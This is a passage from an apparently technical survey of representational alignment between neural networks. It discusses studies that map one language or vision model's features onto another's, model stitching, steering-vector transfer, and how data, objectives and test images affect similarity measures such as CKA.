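CKA does not fit a map, so Murphy and Brostow also tested whether a map could transfer a word's vector from one model to another. They fitted maps on 6,000 words for 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 of the models. They then tested the maps on 300 other words by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's representations while it runs to change its output.

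Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". For each test word, Murphy and Brostow recorded how steering changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. They then compared the effects of the transferred vector with those of the target model's own vector for the same word.

| Map | Correlation, middle layers | Correlation, late layers |
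|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, after evening out each model's variances | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unrestricted linear map (ridge regression) | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation thus recovered 92% of what the unrestricted linear map achieved. Both maps worked fairly well, which the 92% alone does not show because it only compares them with each other. In late layers, the rotated vector made the intended word the top candidate in 97% to more than 99% of tests, depending on the model size group. The groups ranged from about 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, so size cannot have made much difference.

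The theorem of Roeder and colleagues guarantees only an invertible linear map, which, unlike a rotation, may stretch some directions more than others. One reason a rotation might suffice is that transformers rescale each representation to a standard length before a block reads it. Suppose we triple the first of two coordinates. After rescaling, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unchanged, but (1, 1) now points along (3, 1). A linear change to the next weights that didn't affect the first two inputs wouldn't affect any input, so it couldn't correct the third. The network's function therefore fixes the angles between its word vectors.

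But this holds for each model separately, and doesn't explain why two models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow also found that a rotation did no worse relative to a linear map when vision transformers were trained without the standard rescaling. They suggest, but did not test, that the models share angles because the models have learned the same relations between concepts, as the Platonic hypothesis holds.

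### Linear maps between small and large models

Other studies have fitted linear maps directly to representations, usually within one model family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between a layer of a small model and a layer of a larger one. They used these maps to stitch the models together and measured the loss on web text. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average.

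| Small model and layer | Large model and layer | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 of 6 | Pythia-160M, layer 4 of 12 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 of 12 | GPT-2 medium, layer 10 of 24 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 of 26 | Gemma-2 9B, layer 33 of 42 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

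The later layers of GPT-2 medium could use GPT-2 small's features almost as well as GPT-2 small could. But in the Gemma pair, mapping from the small model to the large one gave a higher loss than either model had alone. The pair with the largest models had the biggest relative loss from small to large and the smallest from large to small. Three pairs stitched at different relative positions can't establish a trend with model size.

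Chen and colleagues also found that mapping a small model's representation into the large model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they trained the two maps to undo each other, and a space with more dimensions can hold a copy of the smaller representation regardless of what the large model has learned.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a linear map with a constant term relates any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They fitted maps between the same two Gemma-2 models, at similar relative layer positions, on 10 million tokens of text. Once mapped, vectors from the 2B model steered the 9B model towards mentioning dogs, writing in capitals or answering in French. On multiple-choice questions about behaviour, the mapped vectors' effects on the 9B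 model correlated highly with those of its own steering vectors for most tasks.

The steering results support a linear relation, but Bello and colleagues' second piece of evidence does not. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and tried to predict the 2B model's 16,384 feature directions from the 9B model's. The remaining error was about 114. They called this strong evidence for a linear relation because random matrices gave much larger errors.

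If each feature direction has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the whole table has a norm of √16,384 = 128. Each of the 9B model's directions has 3,584 coordinates, and a least-squares fit with that many unrelated predictors would leave an error of about

128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

The reported error is therefore what we would expect by chance. The random matrices probably had higher error only because their entries were larger. The comparison should not show a relation unless matching features happen to be in the same order in both autoencoders.

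Gemma-2 is also an unusually favourable case for linear alignment. Google trained both the 2B and the 9B model to imitate the predictions of a larger model, and more similar predictions alone should bring the two models' final features closer to a linear relation.

### Which features transfer badly

Chen and colleagues separated structural features of GPT-2 small from semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it was active only in some versions, such as one for food.

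Structural features transferred to GPT-2 medium fairly consistently, while semantic features mostly transferred either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings that have no counterpart in a small model. This would explain why a linear map can relate much of what two models represent, even though the larger model has some features that no linear map from the smaller one can produce.

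Steering vectors also transferred unevenly between the Gemma models. They switched the response into some languages about as well as the target model's own vectors did but hardly worked for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) found a similar limit on fine distinctions. Across 16 models, the correlation between two models' tables of distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Part of this drop is expected, because noise matters more when distances are nearly equal.

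The correlation was 0.33 for sentences that all had the same grammatical form and varied only in content, compared with 0.48 for a mixed set. Fitted linear maps also did worst on the sentences with the same form. Like the GPT-2 results, this suggests that models share sentence structure more reliably than specific content.

### Reading one model through another's output layer

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) applied the idea of mapped accuracy to language models. They fitted a linear map from one model's final representation to another's, then used the second model's output layer to choose each token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

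| Weaker model | Alone | Through the stronger model's output layer | Stronger model | Alone | Through the weaker model's output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-270M | 22 | 21 | Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | 68 |
| Gemma3-270M | 22 | 20 | Llama3-8B | 58 | 49 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 42 | 28 | Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | 69 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 42 | 36 | Llama3-8B | 58 | 58 |
| Llama3-8B | 58 | 48 | Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | 68 |

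Accuracy depended on which model supplied the features, not on which supplied the output layer. Features from Qwen2.5-7B scored 68% when mapped into the output layer of Gemma3-270M, which alone did no better than guessing. As with PNASNet-Large and ResNet-v2-152, the map carried over the source's answers instead of reproducing the target's features, so the high score is weak evidence that the two models share features.

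Of the 34 model pairs tested on free-text generation, every pair whose source model had fewer than 4 billion parameters performed poorly. Gorbett and Jana take this to mean that the source's capacity is the limiting factor. That is reasonable, but the small models may have had less to transfer, in which case the threshold reflects their ability rather than their alignment with the target models.

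They also concluded that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. Maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B gave 0% accuracy when fitted a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the networks. However, the test appears to have sent the mapped representations straight to the output layer, which is not built to read middle layers. Chen and colleagues' middle-layer maps worked much better when the target model's remaining layers ran as usual, though only within model families.

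Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from the middle layers of different model families in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven models, which came from three families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each target layer, the map could use a weighted mix of all the source model's layers, then apply a transformation that was not purely linear.

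The best-matching layers came in roughly the same order in both models, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. For models of similar size, using only the source layer at the same relative position lowered the main retrieval score from 0.83 to 0.73. This fits Yamins and Nayebi's account of features spread over several layers.

Sudakov and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, and these scored only 0.54. This is weak evidence against linear alignment. They used about 1,000 prompts, fewer than the number of units in a layer, so overfitting alone could explain the low score.

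### How much do family, tokenizer and training text explain?

In an informal test of six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, two Llama models had much more similar representations than pairs from different families. The highest debiased CKA between any two layers was 0.91 for the Llama models and 0.18 to 0.22 for four pairs from different families. With a linear map between the Llama models, a transferred sports news classifier reached 97% accuracy in the larger one, compared with 98.6% for a classifier trained there. Between Gemma and Qwen, transfer accuracy was about 71% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

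Differences in the inputs probably explain much of the gap between these scores and the 0.78 that Murphy and Brostow report between families, or the 0.76 they found when they compared activations instead of word vectors. Murphy and Brostow averaged each word's activations over many snippets of text, which removes most of what is specific to one context, while the informal test compared individual passages. Models from different families may therefore represent the general relations between words similarly, but particular passages much less similarly.

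The 0.91 score also overstates how much the two Llama models learned in common, because it came from the first layer, where a shared tokenizer and similar input vectors would make the representations alike. Their last layers still scored 0.89, so the family effect isn't limited to the input.

Tokenizer similarity matters a great deal for generating text. Gorbett and Jana measured how often two tokenizers put the same token at the same place in a text. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, this match rate correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the generated text. Pairs that worked well had match rates of at least 0.67, and pairs that failed had rates of at most 0.24. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 come from different companies, but both use tokenizers based on one that OpenAI released, which may be why they work well together.

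That correlation doesn't show that models with different tokenizers have different features. Suppose one model splits "unhappily" into "un" and "happily", and another splits it into "unhapp" and "ily". Just before the word, the first model's final representation predicts "un", but the second model's output layer needs a representation that predicts "unhapp". Generation can therefore fail even if both models represent the meaning in the same way. Murphy and Brostow avoided the problem by choosing words that every tokenizer keeps whole, and found strong alignment between all five families.

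Shared training text seems to explain less, at least for word vectors. Removing word co-occurrence statistics lowered the score only from 0.78 to 0.72, though these statistics capture only part of what two bodies of text share. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested a more extreme case, a small model trained only on French. A rotation between its word vectors and those of GPT-2 found the right translation for 69% of held-out words. The figure was 25% with an English model of the same architecture that had failed to learn English grammar, although that model had seen 71 times as much text as the French one. Both figures are imprecise because the test used only 48 held-out word pairs, but they suggest that competence matters more than shared training text.

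No study here changes the family, tokenizer and training text one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gap each accounts for. The earlier comparison of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4, which share their text and tokenizer, comes closest. Their high neighbour overlap shows that different architectures alone don't prevent close alignment.

### From text to images and video

Murphy and Brostow also rotated word vectors from language models into networks that process or generate images. These networks included Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images; SDXL, which generates images from text; and vision transformers trained only to sort ImageNet photographs into numbered classes, without any text.

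| Transfer | Measure | Rotation | Linear map | Target's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to Qwen3-VL-2B | Names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to vision transformer | Rise in class score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Vision transformer to language model | Rise in word score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

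Adding the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" to one half of an image of two dogs made Qwen3-VL report an elephant in that half only. Qwen3-VL and SDXL were both trained on images paired with text, so the match with language may come from that training.

The vision transformers are the stricter test, and they partly align with language models. All 437 pairs transferred in the right direction, and a score of 3.10 means the odds of the intended class rose about twentyfold relative to the others. But the target's own vector had more than four times the effect on the same logarithmic scale. About two thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was the broad category rather than the specific object.

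Language-model size made almost no difference here. With linear maps, the average rise in the class score stayed between 3.40 and 3.98 for language models from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Making the receiving model larger did not help either: the success rate of linear maps into Qwen3-VL was 84% for the 2B version and 77% for both the 4B and 8B versions. These figures should have risen if greater capacity steadily brought text and image models together. They fit better with the calibrated global scores for vision and language models, which also rose little with capability.

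In one group of vision models, the DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders, alignment with language fell with size. These encoders learn from images without labels, so Murphy and Brostow had to add a classifier to define the class vectors. The neighbour overlap between those vectors and language models was 0.14, below the 0.17 for the same encoders with random blocks, and it fell by 0.022 per tenfold increase in parameters. The encoders' activations overlapped more, at about 0.22, so the class vectors' low overlap concerns how the features affect the added classifier and doesn't mean that the encoders share nothing with language models.

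Video classifiers of different designs matched one another more closely. Across 30 ordered pairs, a rotation recovered 98% of the steering effect of a linear map. One of the classifiers, an 18-layer convolutional network, aligned with five families of video transformers at least as well as the transformers aligned with one another.

### Does any study isolate depth?

None of these studies isolates the effect of network depth. Murphy and Brostow related alignment to the number of parameters, which depends on both depth and width. Csordás and colleagues compared models with different numbers of layers, but they asked which layers match, not whether deeper models match more closely.

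Existing models would allow a better test, because deeper models sometimes have fewer parameters than shallower ones. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), which studies how repetition affects predictions, points to two SmolLM2 models. The 360-million-parameter model has 32 layers of width 960, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model has 24 layers of width 2,048. The repetition effect was stronger in the deeper, smaller model, so depth and parameter count can have different consequences. An alignment test on this pair would still be imperfect, because the developers trained the larger model on more text.

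The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width, 2,048, and were trained on the same text, but the first has 16 layers and the second has 24. Researchers could map each to models from other families at fixed relative layer positions. If the 24-layer model aligned better, width and training text could not explain the difference, but its slightly better predictions might. Using earlier checkpoints of the 1.4B model with the same loss as the 1B model would help rule that out, although the deeper model would then have had less training.

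## What the training data, objective and test data explain

Larger networks usually learn from more data than smaller ones, and often with a different training objective. Either difference could make networks more alike even if capacity had no effect. The measured alignment also depends on the test inputs, because two networks' features can align on images of animals but not on medical scans.

### Noise and the number of examples

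In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same source. In the simplest version, each input has d coordinates, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the weighted sum divided by the variance of the noise. Each network has one hidden layer of linear units and learns from its own n examples.

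The correlation between what the two networks learn has an exact formula for large n and d. With α = n/d, the reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Along each principal direction of the inputs, a network learns the true weight plus an error. The error has variance σ_ε²/λ, where σ_ε² is the noise variance and λ is the sum of the squared training inputs along that direction.
2. Both networks learn the same true weights, which have variance σ_w², but their errors are independent. If n is larger than d, the correlation is σ_w² / (σ_w² + σ_ε² × average of 1/λ).
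3. The average of 1/λ is 1/(α − 1), and σ_w²/σ_ε² is the SNR.
4. If n is smaller than d, the average is 1/(1 − α), and each network learns only n of the d directions. Two networks with different examples learn partly different directions, which multiplies the correlation by α.

The result is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

The table uses an SNR of 10 and a noise variance of 1. Each hidden layer in this model has only one distinct feature, so the R² of a linear map between the two networks is ρ². The test error, which is the mean squared error on new examples, is (1 − α) × SNR + 1/(1 − α) when α < 1 and α/(α − 1) when α > 1.

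| Examples per dimension, α | Correlation ρ | R² of a linear map | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 7.0 |
| 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 2.0 |

Alignment collapses at α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough effective parameters to fit every training example. At that point, the training inputs barely vary along some directions, and the network fits the noise by giving those directions huge weights. The noise differs between networks, so these weights do too.

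So changing only the number of examples can move the correlation between identical networks from 0.09 to 0.91, which means a trend in alignment needn't come from capacity. The formula can't show how capacity affects alignment. It contains neither depth nor width, because a linear network with more layers or hidden units still computes a weighted sum of d coordinates.

The dip seems to contradict the simplest version of the spare-capacity view, which predicts a peak there. But the dip depends on each network having its own noise. Two copies of this linear network trained on the same examples would learn the same weights at any α. In most experiments on network size, the copies shared their training examples.

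### Why better predictions need not mean closer alignment

Umar and Laio conclude that better alignment does not always mean better generalisation. Above the threshold, the test error depends only on the noise and on α, so at α = 2 it is 2.0 whether the SNR is 1 or 10. The correlation, however, rises from 0.50 at an SNR of 1 to 0.91 at an SNR of 10, because a stronger signal gives the two networks more in common.

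This example is less convincing than it looks because the errors are on different scales. The total variance of the answers is 2 when the SNR is 1 and 11 when it is 10. The first pair of networks therefore explains none of the variance and the second pair explains 82%, so the better-aligned pair also predicts better relative to the total variance.

The table has a stronger example at a fixed SNR of 10. Going from α = 0.5 to α = 1.1 raises the test error from 7 to 11, which is no better than always guessing the average, yet the correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.50. Most of the error at α = 0.5 comes from directions the network has not learned, while at α = 1.1 all of it comes from noise, but the two networks have learned the same directions.

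Nonlinear networks show the same pattern, although the formula doesn't apply to them. For networks with 200 inputs and 20 hidden units that replace negative numbers with zero, alignment was lowest, but not zero, when the number of examples was close to 4,000, the number of weights between the inputs and the hidden units. Umar and Laio also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with up to 25,000 images each, and replaced some labels with random ones. Alignment decreased as more labels were randomized, and it dipped again near the interpolation threshold.

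These nonlinear tests measured how well the nearness of inputs in one representation predicts their nearness in the other, not how well a linear map fits one representation to the other. The two image classifiers in each pair also started from the same initial weights, whereas most other studies compare networks that started from different random weights.

### Rare words and small training sets

Language models show a similar effect of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports that neighbour overlap between text models is higher for common English words than for rare ones. Overlap fell roughly in a straight line as 1/√frequency rose. Random error in an average follows the same inverse square root, halving when the number of examples quadruples. The trend remained when the comparison was limited to words that were a single token in every model, or to one part of speech.

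The same paper uses a regression to predict the alignment of 435 pairs of representations from model properties including size, depth, width, objective and amount of training data. Alignment was higher when the less-trained model of the pair had seen more text or more images. This fits the idea that larger models align better partly because they have seen more data and so have less noise. The regression can't prove this, because size, depth and data tend to rise together in the 30 representations it covers.

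### Most alignment appears early in training

Kapoor and colleagues tracked pairs of image classifiers through the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Most of each pair's alignment up to a rotation appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy stopped rising. The same was true of ResNet-50s trained without labels, and vision transformers showed no systematic increase after the first epoch. Copies of the language model Pythia-160M aligned best after 8 to 10 billion tokens, about 3% of their training. Their alignment then levelled off or fell slightly while their predictions kept improving.

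Two partly trained networks might be alike simply because they are at the same early stage. To check this, Kapoor and colleagues compared each early checkpoint with a fully trained network, and most of the rise in alignment still happened in the first epoch.

This is a problem for the capacity argument and for contravariance, which both explain alignment by the solution that training reaches. A network is far from its final accuracy after one epoch, so if most of the alignment exists by then, reaching the final solution can't be its cause. Kapoor and colleagues instead attribute alignment to the statistics of the inputs, the architecture and the early dynamics of training.

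That last step goes further than the evidence. One epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, which is enough for the labels to shape the features. Kapoor and colleagues did not determine when in the first epoch the alignment appears, and they acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes that matter for the task. They also didn't test whether larger networks align more than smaller ones after one epoch. If larger networks do, capacity could still matter by affecting early training.

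*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports similar timing in a comparison of Pythia models with brain recordings. During training, the models' similarity to the recordings rose before their task performance did.

Predictions follow a different course. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the output probabilities of Pythia models that differed only in their random starts. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found four phases:

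- Up to about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability.
- Up to about step 256, they learn how common each token is, and their predictions quickly become more alike.
- Up to about step 2,000, they begin to use context, and their predictions move apart.
- After that, the predictions of the larger models slowly become more alike again, while those of the smallest models do not.

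Each model kept getting better at predicting text, even while the copies were moving apart. All five sizes trained on the same text, so more data can't explain why the larger models converged again. This is some of the best evidence that capacity has its own effect, although the larger models were also more accurate. But convergence here means lower KL divergence, which doesn't guarantee linear alignment. It was also uneven, and predictions of rare tokens ended up further apart than before training.

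### What untrained networks already share

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that much of the similarity between trained models is left over from their shared architecture.

The comparison doesn't establish that any of the 0.612 similarity between trained networks is left over from the 0.864 between untrained ones. Untrained networks can look alike simply because they process the same inputs, and Klabunde and colleagues note that two random networks can even score higher than two trained on the same task. Training may replace this similarity with learned features that the two networks share less completely.

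*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) found that an untrained network matched the primary visual cortex of macaques, an early stage of visual processing, better than any of the trained networks did. Training made a much larger difference to the match with higher visual areas.

### Same images, different labels

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the training data and the task. They first trained pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 and changed the share of training images that the two networks had in common. The fitted CKA rose from 0.45 when the pair shared no images to 0.57 when they shared all of them. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Networks trained on different images from the same dataset were therefore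 about four fifths as similar as networks trained on identical images.

To test the effect of the task, Li and colleagues made 800,000 images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour. They trained the two networks in each pair on the same images but with different labels.

| Labels for the two networks | Number of classes | Fitted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Shape; digit | 8; 10 | 0.01 |
| Two properties each, one of them shared | 80 or 100 | 0.33 |
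| Shape, digit and colour for both | 800; 800 | 0.65 |

The networks in the first row had the same input statistics and architecture, yet their representations were almost unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with the view that these two factors produce most of the alignment. The two studies' findings may be partly compatible, because Kapoor and colleagues looked at every layer and Li and colleagues looked only at the final features, where labels should matter most.

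The rise from 0.01 to 0.65 has another possible cause. The number of classes grows with the overlap, and a network that must tell 800 classes apart has to keep more information about each image. Comparing two networks that both learned only the eight shapes would separate the two causes, because they would share their whole task but have few classes. Li and colleagues did not include such a pair.

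In a third set of experiments, Li and colleagues varied how many classes the networks shared, so that the overlap in data and in task rose together. Similarity increased with the overlap in most cases, but on CIFAR-100 test images it fell from 0.76 to 0.65. They attribute the fall to the wider spread of the features in networks with more shared classes. Wider spread alone can't explain it, because scaling the features uniformly doesn't change their CKA similarity.

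They conclude that data and task together have the strongest effect, because the mutual information between overlap and CKA was 0.360 for data alone, 0.566 for task alone and 0.747 for both. But mutual information measures how well overlap predicts CKA, not whether CKA rises or falls, or by how much. The figure for task alone also comes from a different dataset with only three levels of overlap, so the ranking is not reliable.

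### Face-recognition networks trained on different people

Training classifiers on the same labels favors alignment between their features, as the maps between ImageNet networks showed. Face recognition avoids this effect of shared labels because the people in the test did not appear in training. A network turns each photograph into a vector, and two photographs count as the same person if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

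*Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) compared ten such networks. The networks used five architectures and several training objectives, and were trained on five datasets of 500,000 to 17 million images. The researchers fitted maps between the networks' features on 11,856 photographs, then compared one network's mapped vectors directly with another network's own vectors.

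With a threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of pairs of different people, the networks correctly accepted an average of 96% of pairs of the same person. They accepted 95% when one of the two vectors was mapped linearly from another network, and 91% when the map was a rotation. For many pairs of networks, a rotation fitted on 256 photographs worked almost as well. The test set contains about 3,500 people, so these maps can't have memorised individuals.

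This is strong evidence that networks can share features up to a linear map without sharing training labels. The test is also stricter than mapped accuracy because it uses no classifier through which label information could enter. But a 1% false match rate is lenient, and the maps did less well at stricter rates. Some famous people also probably appear in more than one of the training datasets.

McNeely-White and colleagues found that, within one task, changing the data and the architecture together often made little difference to the features. They conclude that the task is the main or even the only thing that determines the features, but their experiment can't show this because all ten networks had the same task.

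Two of the networks, both 100-layer ResNets trained on the largest dataset, accepted 98.8% and 98.7% of true matches. The only listed difference was that the second network's objective used a random 10% of the people at each training step. The second network mapped noticeably worse to several of the others. The difference in objective is the likely cause, although a single pair can't rule out chance.

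### How much the objective matters

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. When they grouped the models by how similar their representations were, the clearest groups followed the training objective, and there was no obvious grouping by architecture or size. Models trained to match images with text were the most alike, whatever their architecture. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, though, because only the image–text models had trained on the largest datasets.

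Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found much the same in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022), which compared networks with people. Participants saw three pictures and chose the odd one out, and a network's choice was the picture least similar to the other two in its representation. ResNet-50s trained with different objectives agreed with people to very different degrees, whereas different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same. Training on larger and more varied data also helped. The number of parameters made no difference, and the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.10.

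This is indirect evidence about alignment between networks. If two networks each have a correlation of 0.5 with human judgements, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Greater capacity could therefore increase the correlation between networks without increasing their correlation with human judgements.

When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map from each network to the human judgements and tested it on new pictures, the differences between objectives shrank. This suggests that objectives partly change how strongly a network represents a property, and not only whether it does. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, provide similar evidence. Their neighbour overlap with other models is unusually low, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports that most of this gap disappears after sparse autoencoders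 separate the representations into individual features. Measures such as CKA and neighbour overlap may therefore exaggerate the effect of the objective on linear alignment.

The training procedure can also determine how strict a match to expect between networks. Shi and colleagues proved this for linear autoencoders, which compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The decoder can undo any invertible linear map of the compressed numbers, so reconstruction alone determines them only up to such a map. Adding a penalty on large weights rules out unequal stretching, so the numbers are then determined up to a rotation. Such penalties are common in ordinary training, which may partly explain why rotations did nearly as well as general linear maps in Kapoor and colleagues' results.

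The objective is harder to separate from the architecture in language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher CKA among three models that predict the next token than between any of them and FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions. The paper attributes this to architecture more than to data, but FLAN-T5 also learned from different tasks. Neighbour overlap did not distinguish FLAN-T5 from the other models.

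### Agreement depends on the test images

Ciernik and colleagues measured the CKA of every pair of models on 23 image datasets and checked whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs was fairly stable but still varied substantially. It was most stable for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, and changed most on unusual images such as medical scans.

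Features align less well across networks on images unlike those in the training set. Kapoor and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Early layers aligned about as well as on ordinary photographs, but late layers aligned less well, and worst on the sets where accuracy was lowest. Late layers are also wider, so a rotation fitted on a small set of images would overfit them more, which could account for part of the drop.

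The effect also appears within a single test set. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images and measured how similarly two ResNet-18s with different random initializations represented each image. The two networks represented the altered images less similarly than the unaltered ones.

The test images also affect how closely alignment follows accuracy. On single-domain datasets, such as images of flowers, Ciernik and colleagues found that two models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Huh and colleagues measured similarity among their 78 vision models only on photographs of places, so the link they found between capability and convergence might have been weaker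 or stronger with other images.
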